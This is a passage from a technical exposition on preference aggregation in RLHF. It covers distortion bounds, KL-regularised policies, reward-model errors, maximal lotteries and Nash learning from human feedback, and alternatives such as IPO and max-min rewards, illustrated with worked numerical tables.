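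Less average utility can be lost when the vote is more lopsided. For each β, there is a win rate above which the winner must have the higher average utility in any population. The next table gives both quantities, which follow from the shape of the logistic curve.

| β | Largest difference in average utility after an even split | Win rate above which the winner must be better on average |
|---|---|---|
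| 1 | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 52.7% |
| 4.6 | 0.20 | 62.0% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 73.9% |

If β is 4.6, a developer who sees a 70% win rate between two responses can be sure that the majority's choice has the higher average utility, but at β = 10 the same win rate would not be enough to be sure.

Halpern and colleagues define distortion as the worst case over only those populations that could have produced the observed win rates. For two responses with a win rate of 60% and β = 5, the largest possible ratio is 1.22, compared with 2.53 over all populations. The earlier population with a 70% majority comes very close to the 1.22 limit.

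Simulations based on real ratings suggest that typical losses are smaller than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes two such studies, one using ratings of coffee and the other ratings of completions, with choices simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. At β = 4, where K is 2.07, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.23 to 1.32 under two methods that learned from the population as a whole, and 1.06 to 1.09 under a method that took people's groups into account. Even the worst-off group therefore lost far less than K would allow. These figures do not directly estimate the distortion discussed here, which is for the whole population, and two datasets cannot show how often bad cases arise.

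### The zero point and the common β

The ratio also depends on the zero point, which choices do not determine. The next table shows how much the zero point can change the ratio in the population with an 18.7% minority.

| Constant added to every utility | Average utility of a | Average utility of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.107 | 0.001 | 85 |
| 0 | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.287 | 0.181 | 1.59 |
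| 1 | 1.187 | 1.081 | 1.10 |

The difference is 0.106 in every row. If utilities ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the largest ratio of average utilities consistent with an even split at β = 4.6 would fall from 2.35 to about 1.16.

A ratio is therefore meaningful only if zero utility means no value. Saying that a policy achieves 43% of the possible benefit makes sense if a response with zero utility is worthless to the person who receives it. If zero stands for the dullest acceptable answer, the ratio ignores the value that even this answer has. If some answers harm people, the natural utilities of those answers are negative, and the ratio may have no sensible meaning. The absolute differences avoid this problem, but they still depend on what counts as the full range from 0 to 1.

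The bounds also assume that everyone has the same β. The linearisation lemma can be extended to a population in which β varies, by using the steepest tangent and the flattest chord:

K = (highest β / 4) / (σ(lowest β) − 1/2).

If β ranges from 2 to 10, this is 6.6, compared with 5.0 when everyone has β = 10. The balanced construction approaches 6.6 when the minority that cares strongly has β = 2 and the nearly indifferent majority has β = 10. The people with the trivial preference then choose more carefully than the people with the important one.

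Uncertainty about β matters even if everyone has the same β. The rough estimates of β from repeated judgments of chatbot answers ranged from about 4.6 to 14, depending on the typical utility gap. Over that range, K rises from 2.3 to 7.0, and the upper bound on Borda's distortion rises from 5.5 to 49.

### When dissatisfaction is a distance

Metric distortion, another branch of voting theory, bounds the loss by assuming more about people's preferences. It treats people and responses as points in a space, and the farther a response is from a person, the worse it is for them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Distortion is now the average distance between people and the selected responses, divided by the lowest possible average distance.

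The triangle inequality limits the loss even if people make no errors. Suppose half the population is closer to response x than to response y, and let D be the distance between the two responses. Each person in this half is at least D/2 from y, so the population's average distance from y is at least D/4. People in this half are no farther from x than from y, and people in the other half are at most D farther. The average distance from x therefore exceeds the average distance from y by at most D/2. Since D/2 is at most twice the average distance from y, the average distance from x is at most three times the average distance from y.

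Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add random choice to this setting. In their main model, the odds of choosing x over y are the distance to y divided by the distance to x, raised to a power θ. With θ = 2, a person who is twice as far from y as from x chooses x four times out of five. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is minus the logarithm of its distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar reject the usual form, in which the score is minus the distance, because doubling every distance would change the choice probabilities.

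| Rule | Distortion without errors | Distortion with random choices, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland (most majority wins) | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Does not grow with m |
| Random dictator (the favourite of a random person) | 3 | At least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |

Random choices help the Copeland and Borda rules because such choices reveal relative distances. For Borda, the benefit fades as choices become more consistent, and above θ = 2 its distortion grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ). The random-dictator rule does worse with random choices because it relies on one person's top choice, and with 101 responses its distortion is at least 6. Without randomness, the crude random-dictator rule beats Copeland, so Goyal and Sarmasarkar regard the results with random choices as closer to the usual intuitions about these rules.

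These limits do not carry over directly to average utility. Gölz and colleagues point out that distances strongly restrict tastes. If one person finds both a joke and a formal explanation close to ideal, the two responses must be close to each other, so anyone who likes the joke must also like the explanation. People's preferences need not work this way. Ge and colleagues add that minimising cost and maximising utility are different goals when a rule can only approximate the best choice. If cost is 1 minus utility, average utilities of 0.99 and 0.98 have a ratio of about 1.01, but the corresponding costs of 0.01 and 0.02 have a ratio of 2.

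### When utility depends on a few features

In Ge and colleagues' model, the loss depends on the number of features people care about instead of the number of responses. They describe each response by k non-negative features that add up to 1. Each person has k non-negative weights that also add up to 1, and their utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. People rank the responses without error.

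One of Ge and colleagues' rules selects, for each feature, the response that has the most of it, which gives at most k finalists. People then vote among the finalists, and the one with the most first choices wins. Ge and colleagues assume that the set of responses is rich enough for any person's weights to be a mixture of the responses' features. Everyone places a weight of at least 1/k on some feature, so some response must have at least 1/k of that feature. The finalist selected for that feature is then worth at least 1/k² to that person, and so is their favourite finalist. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/k of the population, so its average utility is at least 1/k³. No response can have an average utility above 1, so the distortion is at most k³.

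No deterministic rule can achieve a distortion below the order of k², and the best randomised rule achieves the order of √k. If the rule is not given the features, Ge and colleagues can still guarantee a distortion on the order of k. Adding duplicate responses does not weaken any of these guarantees, because duplicates introduce no new features.

The guarantees are useful if a few features explain people's preferences, but language models usually represent text with thousands of numbers. With 4,096 features, √k is 64 and k² is almost 17 million, so these bounds are much weaker than a K of 2.35. Bradley–Terry choices allow a better bound without any assumption about features because the errors in them contain information about how strong people's preferences are, which error-free rankings lack.

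Ge and colleagues also present an algorithm that finds the choice with the smallest worst-case ratio for a given set of responses and rankings. Like the definition Halpern and colleagues use, it considers only populations consistent with the data, so its guarantee can be much better than the general bound.

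## Training a policy on the fitted reward

If nothing limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy, it always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Developers limit this movement with a KL penalty, which makes the policy divide its probability among several responses. Each response's share then depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order.

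In symbols, the best policy described earlier, π*, gives response x the probability

π*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(x) and average over the responses of any other policy π:

average reward of π − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π and π* are identical. Gölz and colleagues prove that a penalty and a fixed KL limit lead to the same policies, with each λ corresponding to some limit and vice versa.

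Suppose the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.5. The table compares a policy trained on average utility with one trained on a fitted reward that gives the same ranking but undervalues y.

| Response | Reference probability | Average utility | Probability after training on average utility | Fitted reward | Probability after training on fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1% | 0.6 | 3.4% | 0.6 | 21.9% |
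| y | 49.5% | 0.5 | 91.9% | 0.05 | 44.7% |
| z | 49.5% | 0 | 4.7% | 0 | 33.4% |

The first policy has an average utility of 0.480 and the second 0.355, against 0.254 for the reference policy. Moving probability to a rare response such as x uses up much of the KL limit, and x is only slightly better than y, so it is better to use most of the limit on y. The fitted reward makes y look almost worthless, so the second policy uses the limit on x instead. With no limit, both policies would always answer x.

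Small reward gaps also slow training. When a policy computes its probabilities from adjustable scores, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of x is π(x) times the difference between r(x) and the average reward. If all rewards are nearly equal, this gradient is close to zero for every response. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can train a policy slowly for this kind of reason, however accurately it ranks responses. Pooling the choices of people who disagree tends to shrink reward gaps, so it can slow training even when it preserves the ranking. Multiplying the reward by a constant would enlarge the gaps, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

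### How the KL coefficient magnifies reward errors

Because the formula divides rewards by λ before exponentiating them, an error of e in a reward gap multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(e/λ).

| KL coefficient λ | Effect on the odds of an error of 0.1 | Effect of an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | × 1.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.2 | × 2.7 |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | × 148 |
| 0.05 | × 7.4 | × 22,000 |

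Disagreement between annotators easily produces errors of this size. In the earlier comparison at β = 10, the divisive response was better by 0.05 on average, but its fitted gap was 0.78, while the less divisive response's was 1.29. At λ = 0.1, training on the fitted reward multiplies the odds of the less divisive response over the divisive one by about 164. Training on a reward equal to β times average utility would instead have multiplied the odds of the divisive response over the less divisive one by about 148.

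Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that the value of the trained policy depends on errors where the reward is high, because of the exponential. A reward model's average accuracy on its training data may be a poor guide to its accuracy in those regions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls the resulting problem error-regret mismatch. A low training loss guarantees an accurate reward only where the data have good coverage, and optimisation can move the policy to where coverage is poor.

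### An exponential loss with three responses

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most K², or 25 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues show that with a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. Their example uses three responses, a, b and c. At β = 10, suppose 0.018% of people value b at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0.

| Response | Average utility | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c |
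|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.09998 | 50% | 73.1% | 0.0213% |
| b | 0.00018 | 26.9% | 50% | 0.0225% |
| c | 0.99982 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 50% |

The average utility of a is about 555 times that of b, but b is chosen over c slightly more often than a is. The majority likes c so much more than either alternative that its choice probabilities fall where the curve is nearly flat. It picks a over c 0.0123% of the time and b over c 0.0045% of the time, so its preference for a over b has little effect on comparisons with c. Someone in the minority picks b over c almost always and a over c half the time. In these comparisons, one such person offsets about 6,400 people in the majority.

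The fit still ranks a above b if annotators compare the two directly often enough, because a wins 73% of those comparisons. For b to have the higher Borda score, c must appear about 38,500 times as often as each of the others. At 40,000 times, b has a slightly higher reward than a. Gölz and colleagues also obtain the effect with equal sampling by including at least 4·e^β copies of c, or about 88,000 at β = 10.

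None of this matters if the policy can answer c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b probabilities of almost exactly one half each and c practically none. Moving all the probability to either a or b gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. If the KL divergence is limited to that amount, the policy can mix a and b in any proportion but can't give c a meaningful probability. The policy that maximises the fitted reward within this limit therefore answers b. Training lowers average utility from 0.05 to 0.00018, whereas always answering a would give 0.1.

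The next table shows how the construction depends on β when c makes up nearly all the comparison data and the majority values a at 1/β. The ratio is roughly e^β / (3.4·β).

| β | Smallest minority that puts b ahead of a | Average utility of a ÷ that of b | Upper bound with no KL limit (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 3.3% | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 641 | 25 |
| 14 | 0.0003% | 25,000 | 49 |

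At β = 4.6, the construction causes little more damage than the Borda rule might cause anyway. The exponential growth is alarming only if people choose very consistently, and estimates of β from repeated judgments are too rough to determine whether they do.

The example also needs very strong optimisation. When c appears 40,000 times as often as the others, the reward of b exceeds that of a by only 0.002. At λ = 0.1, this difference would multiply the odds of b over a by 1.02, so the policy would continue to give a and b about equally often. Coming near the ratio of 555 would require λ below about 0.0003.

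A larger minority makes the loss smaller but easier to reach. In their full proof, Gölz and colleagues use a minority of 10/(10 + e^β), which is 0.045% at β = 10. The average utility of a is then 220 times that of b, but the fitted reward favours b by about 0.32. At λ = 0.1, the policy answers b 96% of the time, and its average utility is about 1/21 that of the best policy with the same KL divergence.

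Even this result requires c to be nearly impossible under the reference policy. The reward of c is about 7.6 higher than that of b, so training at λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of c over b by about 10^33. Unless the reference probability of c is far below one in 10^33, the policy moves to c and almost everyone benefits. For the result to hold, the comparison data would have to consist almost entirely of answers that the model being trained cannot write.

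Switching to DPO does not avoid the problem. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF still reach the same policy when annotators disagree, if policies are unrestricted and both methods use the same KL coefficient. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO's best policy depends on how developers sampled the compared responses, even with unlimited data.

### When developers mostly compare neighbouring responses

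The examples so far assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If the pairs are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any β, even when the policy is unconstrained. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses in which each narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility.

The population consists of three equal groups, and everyone values the first response at one third. Each new response reduces the utility of the group that likes the current one most to zero, and raises the utility of each of the other two groups by slightly less than half of that loss. Total utility falls, but two groups out of three prefer the new response. The losing group's loss is large and lies on the flat part of the curve, so it cannot outweigh the two smaller gains. The chain of responses begins as follows at β = 10.

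| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.315 | 54.5% |
| x₃ | 0.19 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.285 | 58.4% |
| x₄ | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.246 | 62.6% |
| x₅ | 0 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.216 | 58.2% |

If annotators see almost only neighbouring pairs, the fit can match all these win rates, and the reward rises at each step. x₅ then has a reward about 1.37 higher than x₁, although its average utility is 35% lower. x₁ would win 66% of direct comparisons with x₅, but these are too rare to affect the fit.

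As the chain grows, the average utility of its last response approaches zero, so the ratio of the first response's average utility to the last's grows without bound, but slowly. Once utilities are small, each step lowers the average by about β²/12 times the cube of the average, so the ratio grows roughly as the square root of the chain's length. At β = 10, the chain would need about 350 responses for the ratio to reach 25, the most that the Borda rule can lose with independent pairs.

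A developer who tests each version of a model only against the previous one would collect pairs like these. Comparing some distant versions directly would reveal the problem, because a loop that includes x₁ and x₅ badly fails the odds-product test.

### When the comparison data match the reference policy

In the three-response example, c dominates the comparison data but is almost absent from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues left open how large RLHF's distortion is when the comparison distribution μ equals the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) takes up that question.

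Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. They derive upper and lower bounds on the distortion for several strengths of KL regularisation, and conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between μ and the reference policy and is not a fundamental property of RLHF. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between these two distributions' probabilities. In a regime they call representative, the distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, it is of order β, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant.

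Once the distributions match, training in the three-response example moves the policy towards a better response. If c is common in both, the policy can answer c. If c is rare in both, annotators mostly compare a with b, and a's reward is about 1.0 higher than b's.

The linearisation lemma partly explains the general case. Suppose μ equals the reference policy and developers draw pairs independently. The trained policy π shifts probability towards responses with higher Borda scores, so its average Borda score is at least 1/2, which is the average under μ. The same argument as for the Borda winner then gives U(π) ≥ U(μ)/K.

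Training can thus reduce average utility by a factor of at most K, which is 5 at β = 10. In the mismatched example, training reduced it by a factor of nearly 280. This bound is relative only to the policy before training. Comparing the trained policy with the best policy within the KL limit is harder because it requires bounding the sizes of the reward gaps, which Gölz and colleagues name as the main technical difficulty.

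Clipping can help because it limits those gaps. In the example with the 0.018% minority, when c appears 40,000 times as often as the others, the rewards are 0 for c and about −8.42 for both a and b. If the developer raises every reward below −5 to −5, a and b tie, and the policy keeps giving each about half the time. Its average utility is half the best available within the limit, instead of 1/555 of it. However, clipping would also remove the difference between a and b if the fit had ranked them correctly.

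The result makes the exponential example much less worrying for a developer who compares answers from the reference policy. RLHF is still not as good as the best alternative, because a constant factor can matter a great deal in practice. At β = 10, distortions of 10 and 30 are both "of order β". Nash learning from human feedback guarantees a distortion of at most K under any KL limit and for any comparison distribution.

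B can also be large for ordinary text. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments a model generates one at a time. If two models differ by 0.1 in the log-probability of each token, always in the same direction, the log ratio for a 300-token response is 30. At β = 10, β·B would be 300. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* summarizes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but a modest difference in style could count as extreme by this measure. Two models that express the same content in different words might have a very large B without any practical harm, so the bound may be too pessimistic for long responses.

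### What developers can check

The source of the compared responses is the most useful thing to know. If they were sampled from the reference policy, with the same prompts and sampling settings, the two distributions match by construction. They may not match if the comparisons use other models' answers, or human-written and edited ones. Developers with access to the models that generated the data can calculate the log ratio for a sample of responses. The largest value in the sample is only a lower bound on B, since the sample may not include the worst response. It also helps to sample answers from the reference policy and look for similar ones in the comparison data, because the first sample can miss kinds of answer that annotators never saw.

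The age of the comparisons matters because the reference policy changes. If a developer trains a model on one set of comparisons and uses the result as the reference policy for another round, the old comparisons no longer match the new reference policy. Prompts change as well, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats a mismatch in prompts separately from a mismatch in policies. Both mismatches can make a reward model less accurate on the answers it has to score.

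Collecting new comparisons from the current model addresses this but introduces another risk. In *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study repeated rounds in which the policy generates the data for the next reward model, and so influences how its later answers are scored. They show that standard iterative training, which ignores this influence, can end in what they call alignment collapse. Developers who refresh their data could keep a fixed set of human comparisons outside the loop to test each new reward model.

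Developers should also record whether they clip rewards, at what values, and how many responses the clipping affects. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend bounding the reward for a different reason, to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Rescaling rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 does not bound them. Some systems instead clip the log ratio inside the KL penalty, but the result of Oko and colleagues does not apply to this kind of clipping. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* shows that it changes the objective, so more data may not remove the resulting error.

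### Preference collapse

A policy can also lose the diversity of people's preferences even when the reward model fits every win rate perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute this to the KL-based regularisation and call the extreme case preference collapse.

If x beats y 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is log(60/40), and the best policy's odds are

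π*(x) / π*(y) = π_ref(x) / π_ref(y) × (60/40)^(1/λ).

The next table gives the probability of x when x and y are the only responses.

| KL coefficient λ | Reference policy gives x 50% of the time | Reference policy gives x 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At λ = 0.1, a 60–40 split in preferences becomes a 98–2 split in answers if the reference policy is neutral. Raising λ to 1 reproduces the split exactly in that case, but not if the reference policy favours one response, so no single λ can match people's preferences on every prompt. Xiao and colleagues propose a different regulariser to match them. One way is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), and its odds equal the win odds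 whatever the reference policy.

Matching the split is a different goal from maximising average utility. Suppose 60% of people value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 40% the reverse. Always answering x gives an average utility of 0.60, while answering x 60% of the time gives 0.52. But if the fitted reward favours the wrong response, collapse makes the error worse. In the earlier population with a 70% majority and a 30% minority, which also produced a 60% win rate, always answering X gives an average utility of 0.245, while matching the 60–40 split gives 0.267.

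## Choosing another aggregation rule

If a developer has only pooled comparisons, the win rates are all they know about people's preferences. The standard fit is one way to turn those win rates into a policy, and several other rules use the same data.

| Rule | What it selects | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (standard RLHF) | The response with the highest average win rate | It needs one score per response and favours widely acceptable answers |
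| Copeland (majority-vote labels) | The response that beats the most others by a majority | The result does not depend on how often annotators compared each pair |
| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | A distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average | It has the best worst-case guarantee for average utility |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several rewards whose combined choices reproduce the win rates | It does not force the disagreement into a single score |

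### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is the solution of a game. Two players each name a response, and a random person compares them. The player whose response wins takes one point from the other, so the game is zero-sum. A player who names x against y gains on average the margin M(x, y) = p(x, y) − p(y, x). A win rate of 60%, for example, is a margin of 0.2. Players may also choose at random, and a maximal lottery is a distribution π that does not lose on average to any response y:

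Σ_x π(x)·M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. At least one such distribution always exists.

If one response, a, beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always selects it. Any lottery that sometimes selects another response loses on average to an opponent who always chooses a, because the opponent ties when the lottery selects a and wins more often than not when it selects something else. In the earlier example, a beats b 60% of the time and c 55% of the time, so the maximal lottery always selects a, however often annotators see c.

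When no response beats all the others, the lottery mixes several. The population that illustrated near-duplicates contains such a cycle. At β = 4.6, a beats b 63.9% of the time, b beats c 63.9% and c beats a 54.9%, which gives margins of 0.278, 0.278 and 0.099. Any lottery breaks even against itself, so a maximal lottery must also break even against each response that it uses. This gives two conditions:

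- against a, π(c) × 0.099 = π(b) × 0.278, and
- against b, π(a) × 0.278 = π(c) × 0.278.

The lottery gives a and c about 42.5% each and b about 15%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery's average utility is 0.50, compared with 0.55 from always answering a, the Borda winner. But adding an exact copy of c makes b the Borda winner, while the lottery only splits c's 42.5% between the two copies.

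### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can compute a maximal lottery by linear programming when the list of responses is short, but a language model can give far too many responses for that. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues instead fit a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another for a given prompt. They then train a policy to play the game, aiming for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

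A preference model can represent cyclic preferences, which a single reward cannot. It also estimates each pair's win rate separately, so how often annotators saw a pair affects the accuracy of the estimate but not the value being estimated.

The guarantee for average utility has a short proof, which Gölz and colleagues give. Suppose both players must choose policies within the same KL limit. The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and the equilibrium policy π_N wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any policy within the limit. One of those is π*, the policy with the highest average utility. Write p(π_N, π*) for the average win rate of π_N against π*. Averaging the linearisation lemma over the responses of both policies gives

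0 ≤ p(π_N, π*) − 1/2 ≤ T·U(π_N) − C·U(π*),

and therefore

U(π*) ≤ K·U(π_N), where K = T/C.

K is also the loss that no rule can avoid when each person makes one comparison, so no other rule can give a better guarantee in general. The policy achieves at least 43% of the best average utility at β = 4.6 and at least 20% at β = 10. The proof for the Borda rule uses the lemma twice because it compares responses through the comparison distribution μ. Here μ does not appear, provided that annotators compare every pair often enough. The proof relies on the KL limit only to make the set of allowed policies closed and convex, so the result extends to other ways of keeping a policy near its reference.

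In the earlier KL-limited example, where RLHF answers b, NLHF gives the much better answer a, because a wins most direct comparisons with b.

### What NLHF cannot do

With two responses, a maximal lottery always selects the one with the higher win rate. In the example with the 18% minority, a wins 49.6% of comparisons at β = 4.6, so NLHF selects b, although a's average utility is more than twice b's. The following table shows the results of applying three rules to four populations from earlier sections. In each population, a has the highest average utility.

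| Population | Borda | Copeland | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% minority, β = 4.6 | b | b | b |
| Three-response cycle, β = 4.6 | a | Three-way tie | a 42.5%, b 15%, c 42.5% |
| The same cycle with a copy of c | b | b | a 42.5%, b 15%, c and its copy 42.5% together |
| The β = 10 population in which Borda loses a factor of 8.0 | c | a | a, b or a mixture of them |

Tossing a coin would do better than all three rules in the first row, with an average utility of 0.131 against 0.082 for b. For any two responses that split a population evenly at β = 4.6, a coin toss loses a factor of at most 1.40, while always picking the same one can lose a factor of up to 2.35. The benefit disappears with many responses, because a random choice then rarely picks the good one.

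NLHF is also more sensitive to paraphrases than to exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that even an arbitrarily close copy can affect a maximal lottery. Suppose someone adds a rewording of c to the cycle that beats c 50.1% of the time and otherwise has the same win rates. All of c's 42.5% probability moves to the rewording. This is harmless here because the two answers mean the same thing, but a 50.1% win rate has the same effect when the answers are very different, and a small error in the preference model could reverse the result.

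Small changes in the population matter less when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose preferences together form one. When the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability of one third. If one type's share falls by a percentage point and the others grow by half a point each, the probabilities change to 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. The standard fit would rank one response first after this change and a different one first after the opposite change.

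### The cost of self-play

With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium policy satisfies

π(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(p(x, π)/λ) / Z,

where p(x, π) is the average win rate of x against the policy's own responses. The policy appears on both sides, so developers have to approach the solution in steps. In each step, the policy generates a response, an opponent generates another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. The reward for a given response therefore changes as the opponent changes. Comparing every pair among eight sampled responses takes 28 predictions, whereas a reward model needs only eight scores.

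Cycles make the training less stable. If the policy mostly answers a, the best reply is c. The best reply to c is b, and the best reply to b is a, so a policy that always adapts to its latest opponent can cycle indefinitely. Many algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches an equilibrium, and storing many past copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. They prove that the final policy converges, but only when each response has its own adjustable probability, a condition that neural networks don't meet.

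They also trained summarisation models and compared them with an RLHF baseline, using another language model as the judge. This test measures win rates, which NLHF is designed to raise, so it provides no direct evidence about average utility. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the theory of NLHF with newly collected comparisons is still limited. Its proposed method outperforms earlier RLHF and NLHF methods with the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute budget need not rule out this kind of training.

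### Why IPO also ends at Borda

Azar and colleagues proposed another way to avoid the Bradley–Terry model, called identity preference optimisation (IPO). It belongs to a family of methods that maximise the average of some function of the win rate, minus a KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, taking the log-odds of the win rate gives the same optimum as RLHF. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the win rate unchanged. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its best policy, which in the notation used here is

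π(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(B(x)/λ) / Z.

The exponent contains the Borda score B(x). As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest Borda score, as in RLHF. As with a linear link function, changing the software does not affect how people choose.

IPO does change how far a policy moves for a given λ. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split with a neutral reference policy, RLHF at λ = 0.1 gives the more popular response 98% of the time, while IPO gives it 73% of the time if annotators see both responses equally often. The difference is larger when one response wins every recorded comparison, as always happens if each pair appears only once in the data. The fitted Bradley–Terry gap is then infinite, and DPO can move all the probability to the winner regardless of the KL coefficient. IPO can shift the log-odds by at most 1/(2λ) when the two responses are sampled equally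 often. This protection against overfitting was one of Azar and colleagues' main reasons for proposing the method.

The formulas for IPO and NLHF differ only in the opponent. IPO measures win rates against a fixed distribution, while NLHF measures them against the policy itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's best policy depends on the choice of fixed distribution. Munos and colleagues report that an online version of IPO, which draws comparisons from the current policy, approximates the Nash equilibrium.

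### Several rewards instead of one

Another option is to fit a separate reward to each group and then combine the rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) train the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, an approach called max-min. In the example with the 18% minority, a policy that gives a with probability q is worth q to the minority and 0.1 × (1 − q) to the majority. The lower of these two values is highest when they are equal, at q = 9.1%. Everyone then gets 0.091, about half of the 0.18 average from always answering a. Max-min would choose the same policy if the minority made up 1% of the population or 40%.

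Max-min also depends on each group's zero point, which does not affect the order of average utilities. Adding 0.1 to both of the majority's utilities changes no choices, but it doubles q to 18%. Developers therefore have to set the zero points by some convention.

Park and colleagues (2024) allow intermediate positions between the average and the minimum. One such family, with w_g for the share of group g and r_g for its reward, is

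score(x) = (1/α)·log Σ_g w_g·exp(α·r_g(x)).

As α approaches zero, the score becomes the average reward, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward of any group. If the rewards equal the utilities in the 18% example, a scores 0.085 and b scores 0.080 at α = −2. At α = −3, a falls to 0.063 and b stays at 0.080. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much extra weight to give people who would do badly.

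These methods require data on which choices came from the same person or group. Gölz and colleagues consider it hopeless to cluster users who are anonymous and may have made only one comparison each. Accounting for known groups helped the worst-off group in the simulations described earlier, but the weak results of personal adjustments suggest that developers may not find clear groups in real data.

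A calibrated ensemble needs only the win rates. Halpern and colleagues describe *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 paper by four of them, as fitting a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's. Suppose that, for any two of six options a to f, the one earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time. No single Bradley–Terry reward fits these rates, because if a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the model implies that a beats c 69% of the time. A reward that ranks the options from a to f, with a weight of 60%, and one that ranks them in reverse, with a weight of 40%, together fit the rates exactly. A developer could then show users an answer based on each reward, let them choose between two policies, or sample from both.

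However, different populations can produce the same win rates. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that both have the win rates just described. The first consists of two opposed camps, and 40% of people rank f first. The second consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, all of which place f fourth. A policy that sampled from the two-reward ensemble would give f 40% of the time, although nobody in the second population ranks f in their top three. The ensemble preserves how much people disagree on each pair, but pooled data cannot show whether its rewards correspond to real people.

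### Disagreement about the goal

NLHF's guarantee matters only to someone who wants high average utility, and people who prefer another rule often have a different goal. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. The Borda rule picks red, which has seven pairwise wins to blue's six. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive because most people's favourite is blue, and they recommend maximal lotteries partly because these would pick blue.

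A defender of the Borda rule would point out that red is nobody's last choice, while two out of five people like blue least. Which color has the higher average utility depends on how much people value their second choice. If a first choice is worth 1 and a last choice 0, red has the higher average when a second choice is worth more than 1/3, and blue does when it is worth less.

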